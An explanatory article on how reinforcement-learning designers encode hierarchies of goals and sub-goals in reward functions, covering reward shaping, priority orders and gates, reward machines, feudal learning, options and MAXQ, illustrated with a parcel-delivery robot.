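# Hierarchical goals in the reward functions of AI agents

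## What rewards, goals and sub-goals are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Most of these tasks have parts. For example, an agent that fixes a bug has to find the faulty file before editing it. Designers therefore often describe a task as a hierarchy, with an overall purpose at the top and smaller outcomes beneath it, and they have to decide which of those outcomes should earn reward. This choice affects how fast the agent learns and can change what it learns to do.

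Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a locked room, and the key is elsewhere in the building. The robot must fetch the key, unlock the door and carry the parcel in.

### The delivery task in numbers

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment: where the robot stands, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open, and where the parcel is. In each state the robot can take certain actions, such as moving one square or turning the key. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. For example, turning the key might open a stiff lock nine times in ten. A reward function gives the agent a number at each step.

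"Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A description that left out whether the robot has the key would break this condition, because standing at the door with the key and standing there without it would count as the same state.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Training adjusts the policy, but the agent does not control the reward function or the transition probabilities.

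Suppose the designer pays 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step. To keep the numbers small, suppose also that a good run takes four actions: pick up the key, go to the door, unlock it, carry the parcel through. The rewards are then 0, 0, 0 and 1. What training maximises is the return, the accumulated total over the rest of the run. Most work shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, applying it once more for every further step of delay:

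G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.9, the good run has a return of 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729. A robot that wanders for two steps first gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Without discounting (γ = 1), both runs would have a return of 1, so the reward would not favour the quicker one. Some researchers maximise the average reward per step instead, which suits tasks that never end.

A return belongs to a single run. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward, under a given policy. For the best policy in the delivery task, the figures are these:

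| State | Reward on arrival | Value from there on |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.729 |
| Holding the key | 0 | 0.81 |
| At the door with the key | 0 | 0.9 |
| Door open | 0 | 1 |
| Parcel delivered | 1 | 0 |

Holding the key earns no reward, but it has a value of 0.81 because a reward of 1 is three actions away. Delivery earns the whole reward and ends the run, so the value is then 0.

Values also account for chance. If the lock opens only nine times in ten, the value v of standing at the door with the key satisfies v = 0.9 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × v), where the first 0.9 is the discount for one step and the part in parentheses is the average of what comes next. That gives about 0.89 instead of 0.9.

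The agent needs values because every action available at the start gives a reward of 0, so an agent that compared only immediate rewards would have no reason to go toward the key. An agent with good value estimates goes there because the state with the key has a higher value than the state without it. The designer specifies only the rewards, so the agent has to estimate the values from experience. These values depend on the agent's policy as well as on the building. For an untrained robot that moves at random, having the key has almost no value, because the robot will rarely get from the key to the door.

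### Ends and means

People use "goal" loosely, so this section distinguishes objectives, goals and sub-goals. An objective is the overall purpose, such as everyone in the building getting their post promptly. A goal is an outcome that serves the objective, such as a particular parcel being in a particular room. A sub-goal is an intermediate outcome on the way to a goal, such as the robot having the key or the door being open. A sub-goal need not be one particular state. For example, the robot can have the key on any square of the floor, including squares that lead away from the door. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with occasional guidance from a language model, gives opening a door, entering a room and collecting an object as examples of sub-goals that mark meaningful progress without corresponding to any specific state.

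Goals also differ in why somebody wants them. Terminal goals are ends in themselves, and instrumental goals are means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) applies this distinction to reward. In its example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice looks the same either way, but in the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it would do better to find her a healthier ice cream.

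An instrumental goal lapses when it no longer serves its end, which matters a good deal in reward design. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) describes a person who pockets the car keys to open the car, drive to the supermarket and buy chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out and orders a chocolate pizza. The person can do this without changing what they ultimately want, because the keys mattered only for what the person believed they would lead to.

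Value in a Markov decision process behaves the same way. If somebody bricks up the doorway, the value of holding the key drops to 0 without any change to the reward function, although the agent's own estimate drops only after it learns about the bricks. If the designer had rewarded holding the key, the agent would still receive that reward. This is the basic reason to put ends in the reward function and leave means to the value estimates.

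In chess, the goal is easy to separate from the sub-goals. Van Roy (2025) points out in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, that a player cares about protecting the queen only insofar as it helps to win, so the reward function can simply assign 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one, and 0 to everything else. He considers an accurate specification difficult, and perhaps impossible, in more complex domains. This motivates the distinction between the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward, which the agent trains on.

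The two can differ, for example, when the designer gives reward for a state because good things usually follow from it. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value. *terminal vs instrumental*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that the sum of instrumental values is not meaningful because it may count the same good several times. In the delivery table, the values of the four states before delivery add up to 0.729 + 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.439, although they all come from one parcel worth 1. An agent that received these values as reward would get most of its total before delivery, and in some environments the best policy would then be never to finish the task.

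### Why designers pay for sub-goals anyway

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against rewarding sub-goals. They write that the reward signal should convey to a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their chess example, a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game. They say knowledge about how to do the task belongs in the agent's starting policy or starting value estimates. By this rule, the delivery robot gets 1 for the parcel and nothing for the key.

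The difficulty is that such a reward is sparse. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) defines reward density as the share of all possible transitions that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards when that share is above zero but far below one. The paper sets no threshold, and the definition serves to compare tasks.

Sparse reward is a problem because the agent learns by comparing the returns from different behaviour, and if every run returns 0, it has nothing to compare. Suppose a robot moving at random finds the key in one run out of ten, opens the door in one out of ten of those runs, and carries the parcel through in one out of ten of those. It will get its first reward after about a thousand runs, and one reward is not much to learn from. If it were also rewarded for picking up the key, it would get that reward about once every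 ten runs. Adding extra rewards of this kind is called reward shaping.

How much sub-goal rewards help depends heavily on the size of the task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in DoorKey, a grid world much like the delivery example, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. They gave each agent 3,000 training runs, repeated the training with ten random seeds and measured success over the last 100 runs. In a room of 5 by 5 squares, agents with only the final reward succeeded 99.8% of the time, and agents with hand-written shaping rewards for sub-goals succeeded 99.9% of the time. In a room of 8 by 8 squares, where the final reward is farther away, the figures were 2.3% and 100%.

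Not every kind of extra reward helped. Wang and colleagues also tried a general-purpose curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and contains no information about keys or doors. It did not raise success in the larger room above 1% at any of the three strengths tested. Hand-written shaping did not help in every task either. In FourRooms, a navigation task without a chain of sub-goals, it lowered success from 27.2% to 17.7%. In a task where the agent must move a ball before it can use the key, success stayed below 1% with or without shaping.

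Molinghen and Lenaerts go further and argue that the frequency of reward is a poor measure of difficulty. They built a small environment with 101 transitions, 3 of which gave a reward, and then removed up to four of the unrewarded transitions. This raised the reward density, yet an agent exploring at random reached the exit less often. They think it matters more whether the agent is rewarded at bottlenecks, the steps that every successful run must go through. They use the term "zero-incentive dynamics" for cases where a bottleneck gives no reward. In the delivery task, picking up the key and unlocking the door are both unrewarded bottlenecks.

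Their main test used a cooperative grid world in which agents must cross laser beams to reach the exits. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that its teammates can pass. Crossing a beam is necessary but brings no reward. When the researchers added a shared reward for the first time each agent crossed each beam (in a form meant to leave the best policy unchanged), the agents learned a good policy much faster. The researchers then delayed that reward by one to four steps. The density of reward was the same in every version, but the sooner the reward followed the crossing, the better the agents did. This suggests rewarding the robot as soon as it picks up the key, or very soon after.

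Sutton and Barto's warning and these results do not really contradict each other, because the warning concerns which behaviour earns the highest return once learning has finished, while the experiments test whether the agent makes progress in the time available. A designer with an 8-by-8 room and 3,000 runs has a strong reason to reward the agent for getting the key, despite the risk that the textbook describes, but in a 5-by-5 room that reward brings no benefit.

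### Where a hierarchy can enter

A designer who wants the agent to use the hierarchy can put it in the reward function. There is still one agent with one policy, and its reward is still a single number at each step, but that number now includes bonuses for the key and the door as well as the reward for the parcel. Wang and colleagues cite +0.2 for picking up a key as a typical bonus. The agent has no explicit representation of sub-goals, and the hierarchy affects it only through the pattern of its rewards.

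A designer can also split the agent into levels and give each level its own reward. A lower-level worker might receive a pseudo-reward for reaching the key, even if the parcel never arrives, while the level above it receives reward only for deliveries. The upper level chooses among courses of action that each last many steps, such as "fetch the key". This is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning. In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) survey the field's main constructs, including options (courses of action with their own policy and stopping condition) and policies that take a goal as an input. They find that it is still unclear what makes a structure good or which problems benefit from one.

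The hierarchy can also be in a planner, a component that sets sub-goals while the agent runs. If the robot finds the door already open, a planner can drop "fetch the key" and go straight to "carry the parcel through", whereas a fixed bonus for the key would still reward the robot for fetching it. The planner does not have to learn from reward; it could be an ordinary search program that uses a map of the building.

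Real systems mix these. In *HIPIF* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, the model proposes its own sub-goals as it works. Training separately penalises mistakes in carrying out a sub-goal and badly chosen sub-goals, such as one that refers to an object that isn't in the scene.

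## Writing a tree of goals as one reward function

A designer who puts the hierarchy into the reward function has to turn a phrase such as "everyone gets their post promptly" into a formula that a computer can evaluate at every step. Software engineers have a similar problem when they have to turn a client's broad aim into requirements they can test. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, they write the aim at the top of a tree and split each goal into sub-goals until a sensor or program can measure every leaf (a goal at the bottom of the tree).

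A goal can split into subgoals in two ways. After an AND split, the parent goal holds only if all its children hold. To deliver the parcel, for example, the robot must get the key, open the door and carry the parcel in. After an OR split, one child is enough, so the robot might open the door with the key or get the porter to open it.

### From a tree to a number

*GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) compiles such trees into reward functions. Its main example is a rover that learns to park. The top goal has four sub-goals: park properly in an open spot, avoid collisions, finish quickly, and choose a spot with enough free space for disabled parking. The developer gives each leaf a utility function, which turns a sensor reading into a score between 0 and 1. For example, the GPS unit measures the distance to the centre of the spot, and a bumper sensor measures pressure. The common scale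 keeps readings with large numerical values from dominating the total.

The developer also puts a weight on each branch. In the example, avoiding collisions has a weight of 3, parking properly and finishing quickly have 1 each, and free space has 0.5, which makes 5.5 in all. The program then works upward from the leaves. At an AND split it takes the weighted average of the children, and at an OR split it takes the smallest or largest weighted score, whichever the developer has chosen. By default, low scores are good, so the result is a cost that the rover should minimise:

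cost = (1/5.5) × parking + (3/5.5) × collisions + (1/5.5) × time + (0.5/5.5) × space

Here "parking" is the average of two leaf scores, for position and angle. "Collisions" is the average of the bumper pressure and a score for being close to objects.

With the tree, a developer can see which goal each term comes from and change a priority without editing code. But the translation changes what AND means. In requirements engineering, a parent goal fails if one child fails, but in a weighted average the other children can make up for it. When the rover hits something at full pressure, the collision term adds about 0.35 to the penalty. The worst parking on the scale, at the latest possible time, adds about 0.36. So at any one moment the formula penalizes a collision slightly less than being late and badly parked, despite the collision term's weight of 3.

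The OR split also has a problem. The rover measures its distance from objects with a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and the formula uses the smaller of their weighted costs. The lidar has a weight of only 0.3, which could reflect poor performance in fog. Suppose the radar detects a nearby object, for a cost of 0.9, and the lidar misses it in the fog, for a cost of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The formula then uses 0.03. The low weight was supposed to reduce the lidar's influence, but it makes the lidar reading more likely to count. Using the larger cost would have avoided this. A tree probably makes such mistakes easier to find than nested code does, but the developer still has to look for them.

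Chan and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. Besides the rover demonstration, they drew a goal tree for a published formula that other researchers had used to evolve an antenna for a NASA spacecraft, and compiled the tree back into the same formula. They did not compare agents trained with and without the method in either demonstration, and an expert still has to choose the goals, the measurements and the weights.

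### Sums, priorities and conditions

Weighted sums are also common in training language models, where the goals are often the criteria of a rubric, a marking scheme for answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for an answer as the sum of its scores on the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight. This loses information because, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, answers that satisfy different criteria can get the same reward.

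Suppose the robot earns 10 points for the delivery and 4 points each for restocking a printer, emptying a bin and returning a trolley. It has time for either the delivery or all three minor jobs. Under a weighted sum, the minor jobs total 12 points, so the robot does them instead of the delivery.

Under a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, the designer compares plans on the delivery alone and uses the minor jobs only to break ties, so the robot makes the delivery. A third option is a condition, or gate, that counts the minor jobs only if the parcel has arrived. The delivery then scores 10 and the minor jobs alone score 0.

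A weight of 13 for the delivery would make the sum favour it too, but no finite weight makes the sum agree with a strict priority order in every case. Suppose that the next day there is time for everything, but the minor jobs slow the robot down a little, so that the chance of delivering the parcel falls from 0.91 to 0.90. Under a strict priority order, the robot still skips the minor jobs. Under the sum, it skips them only if 0.01 times the weight of the delivery is more than 12, which requires a weight above 1,200. If the difference in probability were 0.001, the weight would have to be above 12,000, and the required weight grows without limit as the difference gets smaller.

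The table shows what the robot should do under each rule, with the original 10 points for the delivery.

| Situation | Weighted sum | Strict priority | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the delivery or the minor jobs | Minor jobs (12 against 10) | Delivery | Delivery (10 against 0) |
| Time for both, but the minor jobs lower the chance of delivery from 0.91 to 0.90 | Both (21 against 9.1) | Delivery only | Both (19.8 against 9.1) |
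| Delivery impossible today | Minor jobs | Minor jobs | No preference, as everything scores 0 |

The last row shows a drawback of gates. If the robot cannot yet make the delivery, because the door is jammed or it has not learned how, a gate gives it no reason to do anything else useful.

Suppose a designer ranks policies by how well they do on several reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward function can reproduce that ranking only if the ranking rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes strict priority orders and rules such as "do as many minor jobs as possible, provided that at least 95% of parcels arrive". The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as when no policy can reach 95%.

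This theorem is about the ranking of all policies, good and bad. If the designer only wants one particular policy to rank highest, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function achieves this. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward function ranks the imperfect ones. The theorem does not rule out the gate in the table. Unlike the 95% rule, which is about an average over many runs, the gate applies within a single run, and the reward can depend on whether the parcel has arrived as long as the state includes that information.

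A designer who wants strict priority therefore needs a different learning algorithm. The one in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) keeps a separate set of value estimates for each reward. In each state, it finds the actions whose value for the first reward is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by the second reward. If delivery is worth 1 and the tolerance is 0.02, the robot will do the minor jobs even if they lower the chance of delivery from 0.91 to 0.90. Small losses can add up because the tolerance applies at every step, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss in the first reward is at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, which is 0.2 in this example if γ = 0.9.

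The algorithm also provably reaches the exact priority order in finite problems, but only if the tolerance is smaller than every gap between the values of two actions. The designer usually can't know those gaps in advance, but doesn't need to know what delivery rate is achievable, as they would to set a sensible threshold. The algorithm does not guarantee safe behaviour while the agent is still learning.

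Gates are already in use for language models. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and divided the criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. They chose this rule because, in a plain sum, good marks on additional criteria could offset a failure on an essential one. With one of their training sets, the model averaged 78.1 on 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. The gate was one of several changes, so its contribution is unclear.

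Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested the combining rule more directly. They trained the same language model several times, changing only how the reward combined the criteria. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model scored 66.4 with a weighted sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with their own method, a softer gate. The three methods ranked in the same order on a second model. Suppose credit for using evidence depends on the facts being right, and the program that judges the answer gives 0.9 for the use of evidence but only a 0.5 probability that the facts are right. If the softer gate lets a criterion keep a fifth of its credit when its prerequisite fails, the evidence counts for 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54. It would count for 0.9 in the weighted sum, and for 0 with a hard gate that treats 0.5 as a failure.

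Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when the judge makes mistakes, because one wrong verdict can remove credit that the answer deserved. If that explains the low score, hard gates should work better where the condition is easy to check, such as whether a door is open, which a sensor can detect quite reliably.

### Putting the sub-goals in order

So far, the reward has not depended on the order in which the robot reaches its goals. In the delivery task, the lock forces the robot to fetch the key, then open the door, then bring in the parcel. But suppose people sometimes prop the door open. The building manager still wants the robot to fetch the key and unlock the door before bringing in the parcel, so that the lock records who entered. The designer wants to give a reward of 1 for a run in this order and 0 for any other run.

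When the robot is in front of the open door with the key and the parcel, it may have fetched the key and unlocked the door, or it may have found the door propped open and picked up the key afterwards. The current state is the same in both cases, so a reward function that depends only on the current state and action must give the same reward for carrying the parcel in, rather than 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The designer could add a bonus for the moment of unlocking, but a robot that unlocked the door and then wandered off would get it too.

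A reward machine solves this problem. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe the idea in *Reward Machines*. It is an automaton, a device with a small number of internal states that moves from one to another when certain events happen. For the delivery it could look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing done | Robot picks up the key | 1 | 0 |
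| 1: key fetched | Robot unlocks the door | 2 | 0 |
| 2: door unlocked | Parcel arrives in the room | End | 1 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state. If the robot carries the parcel through a door that is propped open, the machine is still in state 0 or 1, and the reward is 0. To earn the reward of 1, the robot has to shut the door and unlock it.

The agent's policy takes the state of the building and the state of the machine as input. If each combination of the two counts as one state, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary learning algorithms work. The machine adds just enough memory to distinguish the relevant histories.

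The designer also has to write a labelling function, which maps what happens in the environment to the events that have occurred. The wording of the events matters because if the second event were "the door is open" instead of "the robot unlocks the door", a door propped open would satisfy it as soon as the robot had the key.

Reward machines can also specify what an agent should avoid. In an example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, an agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. If it steps on one, the machine goes to a final state and the run ends without reward. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines reward machines with a rejecting state as well as an accepting one.

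The designer has to write the machine anyway, so the learning algorithm can use it too. After each step, the algorithm can work out what reward the same step would have earned in every other machine state and learn from all of those cases. A robot that walks to the door without fetching the key therefore still learns something about walking there after fetching it.

A machine with finitely many states can require three visits to a charging point by using one state per visit, but it can't keep a count that grows forever. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that reward machines cannot express requirements on an infinite sequence, such as returning to the charger endlessly. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, can express them.

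Another option is to put the order of the goals into the goal model. Leung, Shen and colleagues do this in *Goal Modelling for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using a notation called Goal Net in which arrows show which goal can follow which. The notation can also mark a group of goals that the agent must reach, in any order. One policy chooses the next goal from those the model allows, and another, with its own reward, pursues it.

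They tested this in three simulated environments, with five training runs per method. In the first, the agent had to get a yellow or a green key, open the matching door and reach a goal square. The positions changed in every episode, and the agent earned more reward for finishing sooner. Their method learned faster than an agent with a reward machine and ended with a higher average reward than DAQN, an earlier two-level method. DAQN's upper level used a simplified description that left out where things were, so it could not use route length to choose between the keys.

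In the third environment, a set of 30 simulated kitchens, the agent had to close the fridge and then switch off the light. If it switched off the light first, the episode ended with a reward of 0. DAQN did about as well as Leung and colleagues' agent here, because the order was fixed and the upper level had nothing to choose. The comparison with reward machines is not entirely even, because Leung and colleagues' agent and DAQN both used a technique that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did reach, and the reward-machine agent did not.

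### Tasks that need memory

The propped door is one case in which a reward based on the current state is not enough. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

One of their examples has this structure. Suppose the robot can turn left or right at each of two junctions, and both turns at the first lead to the second. The designer will accept left then right, or right then left, but not the same turn twice. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b at the first junction and c and d at the second. The acceptable routes earn a + d and b + c, and the other two earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable routes cannot both earn more than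 both of the others. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor on every route.

If the state also recorded the first turn, the reward at the second junction could depend on it, which would solve the problem. A reward machine can supply that record. Abel and colleagues give another example of a task people might well ask for. In a grid where the state is the agent's position, no Markov reward function can express "always move in the same direction" if any of the four directions will do.

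These cases are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. It runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem), but it needs a complete description of the environment. This restricts its use, because they also show that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments, such as two buildings, without having one that works in both.

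These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out what must be true of goals for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that reward can encode only goals that are comparable and commensurable. Comparable means that, for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Commensurable means roughly that enough of one good can make up for a loss of another. Strict priority fails the second requirement, since no number of emptied bins makes up for a lower chance of delivery.

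### Sub-goals that nobody states

All of these methods start from written goals. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that users leave unstated because they expect them to be met anyway. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She wants to see the city centre on the way, but doesn't mention this because she believes that every route goes above ground, across the river and through the centre. The agent knows about the metro and takes her there underground.

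The city centre is a bottleneck, in the previous section's sense, only in the tourist's picture of the city. In the method of Tulli and colleagues, the agent starts with a set of pictures that the user might have and lists the bottlenecks in each as candidates for unstated sub-goals. It then works out which combinations of them it can achieve on the way to the goal. If it can achieve all of them, it does so without asking. If not, it asks the user about particular ones, starting with those it can't reach at all, and chooses its questions so as to need as few as possible.

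In simulated mazes of 8 by 8 squares, the agent asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck. In a four-room layout of the same size, there was no reduction, because there were few bottlenecks to ask about. The calculation took about five minutes even for these small grids.

Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people videos of two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single question about a critical bottleneck. Of the participants, 68.5% said they would rather buy the second. This suggests that people prefer to be asked fewer questions, but since the participants only watched videos, the study doesn't show how well the method works for learning what people want in practice.

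The method also assumes that users answer truthfully and recognise their own sub-goals when the agent asks about them. It only looks for sub-goals that the user considers unavoidable. For example, a manager might forget to say that the robot shouldn't scratch the floor. The manager doesn't believe that every route leaves the floor unscratched, so this requirement isn't a bottleneck and the robot would not ask about it.

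## Giving each level of the hierarchy its own reward

Most of the reward functions in the previous section score the agent as a whole. If the robot fetches the key and then drops the parcel, it gets a low total, which doesn't show that it fetched the key successfully. Giving each level its own reward avoids this, but the part that fetches the key may then do so in a way that makes the rest of the job harder.

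### Rewarding a worker for obeying

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes an early, strict version of this idea, modelled on a feudal estate. Each level is a learning program, and every level except the lowest manages the one below. A manager can't move the robot itself and can only give the next level down a command, then reward or punish it.

Under their central rule, "reward hiding", a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. If the command is "fetch the key", the worker gets its pseudo-reward for fetching the key even if the parcel never arrives. If the worker ignores the command and takes the parcel in through a door it finds propped open, it gets no pseudo-reward, even though the manager's task was to deliver the parcel.

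The rule solves a problem early in training, even though the second case looks perverse. The manager's commands are often mistaken at that stage, so a worker whose reward depended on the final outcome would rarely get any. Under reward hiding, the worker can become good at fetching keys before the robot has delivered a single parcel. Managers also learn only from commands that the levels below carried out. Otherwise a manager might assign a high value to the command "go north" because the worker once went east and found the goal.

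The second rule, "information hiding", limits what each level observes. A manager observes the world only in as much detail as its own commands need. The worker observes its current command but not the command its manager received. A higher manager observes whether the level below carried out a command and at what cost, but not how. This keeps each level's learning problem small.

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter the same way, and so on, and gave each region a manager. A manager could command a move to the region to the north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal inside the current region. The feudal agent was slower at first than an ordinary one-level learner, because many of its moves did not carry out the commands and the managers learned nothing from them. Later it learned much faster, because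 a manager that had learned which part of the maze contained the goal could send the agent straight there. The pattern was similar after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The trained agent also made some poor moves, such as tending to go north from one square when the shorter route was south. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to how they had divided the maze. They also note that a worker has to learn every command its manager might give, including useless ones, and that a manager with a coarse view may be unable to distinguish situations that call for different commands, which can make the task insoluble.

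### Options and MAXQ

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the upper level instead selects an option, a course of action with three parts: the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing actions, and a condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

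The upper level observes the state when an option ends and then chooses the next one. It learns from the main task's reward. If an option lasts k steps, the return from choosing it is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ × (value of the state where the option ends)

Suppose fetching the key takes six steps without reward, and the robot then needs four more steps to deliver the parcel for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the value when the robot gets the key is 0.9³, or 0.729. The value of choosing "fetch the key" is therefore 0.9⁶ × 0.729, or about 0.39.

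In the simplest case, the designer writes the options' policies by hand and the lower level needs no reward. To let an option learn its policy, Sutton and colleagues assign a number to each state where the option may end. For example, an option for leaving a room by one doorway gets 1 for ending there and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room. Training maximises the task reward collected along the way plus this final number. The option's reward therefore still includes the main task's penalties, such as one for a collision, whereas a feudal worker's reward includes only those its manager passes on.

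Options can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues calculated the value of every square in a grid of four rooms, with the goal in a doorway. Correct values spread outward from the goal by only one square per round of calculation when planning used single moves, but they reached all four rooms in two rounds when it used options for walking to each doorway.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a hierarchy that can have any number of levels. For each sub-task, the designer specifies when it ends, which actions or smaller sub-tasks it can use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward is typically 0 for ending at the sub-goal and a negative number, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

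MAXQ's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that has to pick up a passenger at one of four places and drop them at another. Each action has a reward of −1, and completing the trip adds 20. The root task uses two sub-tasks, "get the passenger" and "put down the passenger", and both use a third, "navigate to a given place". Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger and the trip will take seven moves. Reaching the passenger and picking them up gives −2, and the rest of the trip gives 20 − 8 = 12, so the state has a value of 10. MAXQ stores the −2 and the 12 separately, so it can reuse what it has learned about getting passengers whatever the destination.

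The pseudo-reward must not enter these sums, because the parent would treat a pseudo-reward of −100 as real reward. MAXQ therefore learns two sets of estimates for each sub-task, one with the pseudo-reward for choosing actions within the sub-task and one without it for the parent to use.

| Level | What it observes | What it chooses | What it earns reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal manager | A coarse view of the state, and the command from above | A command for the level below | Carrying out the command from above |
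| Feudal worker at the lowest level | The detailed position and its command | A single action | Carrying out its command |
| Upper level with options | The state when an option ends | The next option | The main task's reward |
| Learned option | The state while it runs | A single action | The main task's reward while it runs, plus a number for where it ends |
| MAXQ sub-task | The parts of the state that matter to it | A smaller sub-task or a single action | The main task's reward while it runs, plus a pseudo-reward for where it ends |

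Much of MAXQ's benefit comes from leaving out information that a sub-task doesn't need. Navigation depends on the taxi's position and its target, but not on where the passenger is. With such simplifications, MAXQ stores 632 values for the taxi problem, compared with 3,000 for a one-level learner. Without them, it would need 14,000. Dietterich tested both versions on a harder taxi task, in which moves sometimes went astray and passengers sometimes changed their destination soon after pickup. With the simplifications, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and the one-level learner needed roughly twice as many to do as well. Without the simplifications, MAXQ took longer to converge than the one-level learner.

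### The worker that takes the nearest exit

When the reward is split, every level can do well by its own measure while the agent as a whole does badly. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside it, and each step gives a reward of -1. Exit A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while exit B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. The designer defines "leave the room" as a sub-task with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both exits.

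| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from there to the goal | Total steps | Worker's return with 0 at both exits | Worker's return with −10 at A and −4 at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10 | 13 | −3 | −13 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | −5 | −9 |

With a reward of 0 at both exits, the worker goes to A, since a return of −3 is better than −5. The upper level then takes the best route from A, and the robot needs 13 steps instead of 9. Neither level can improve its own return by changing only its own policy.

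Dietterich calls such a policy recursively optimal, meaning that each sub-task's policy is the best one for that sub-task's own rewards, given the policies of the sub-tasks below it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy permits. Going through B is hierarchically optimal here. MAXQ provably converges to a recursively optimal policy, which may be the 13-step route.

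Even a hierarchically optimal policy can be worse than the best possible policy, because the hierarchy may rule the best policy out. When Sutton and colleagues put the goal in the middle of a room and gave the agent only the doorway options, the best it could do was walk between doorways until it happened to reach the goal. It did better in the long run when it could also choose single moves.

In the two-exit example, the designer can correct the worker by changing the pseudo-reward to −10 at A and −4 at B, which are the values of those squares for the main task. The worker's return then equals the robot's real return, so it chooses B. Using values as rewards is safe here, despite the warning in an earlier section, because the sub-task ends at the exit. The worker therefore receives the value only once, in place of the later rewards.

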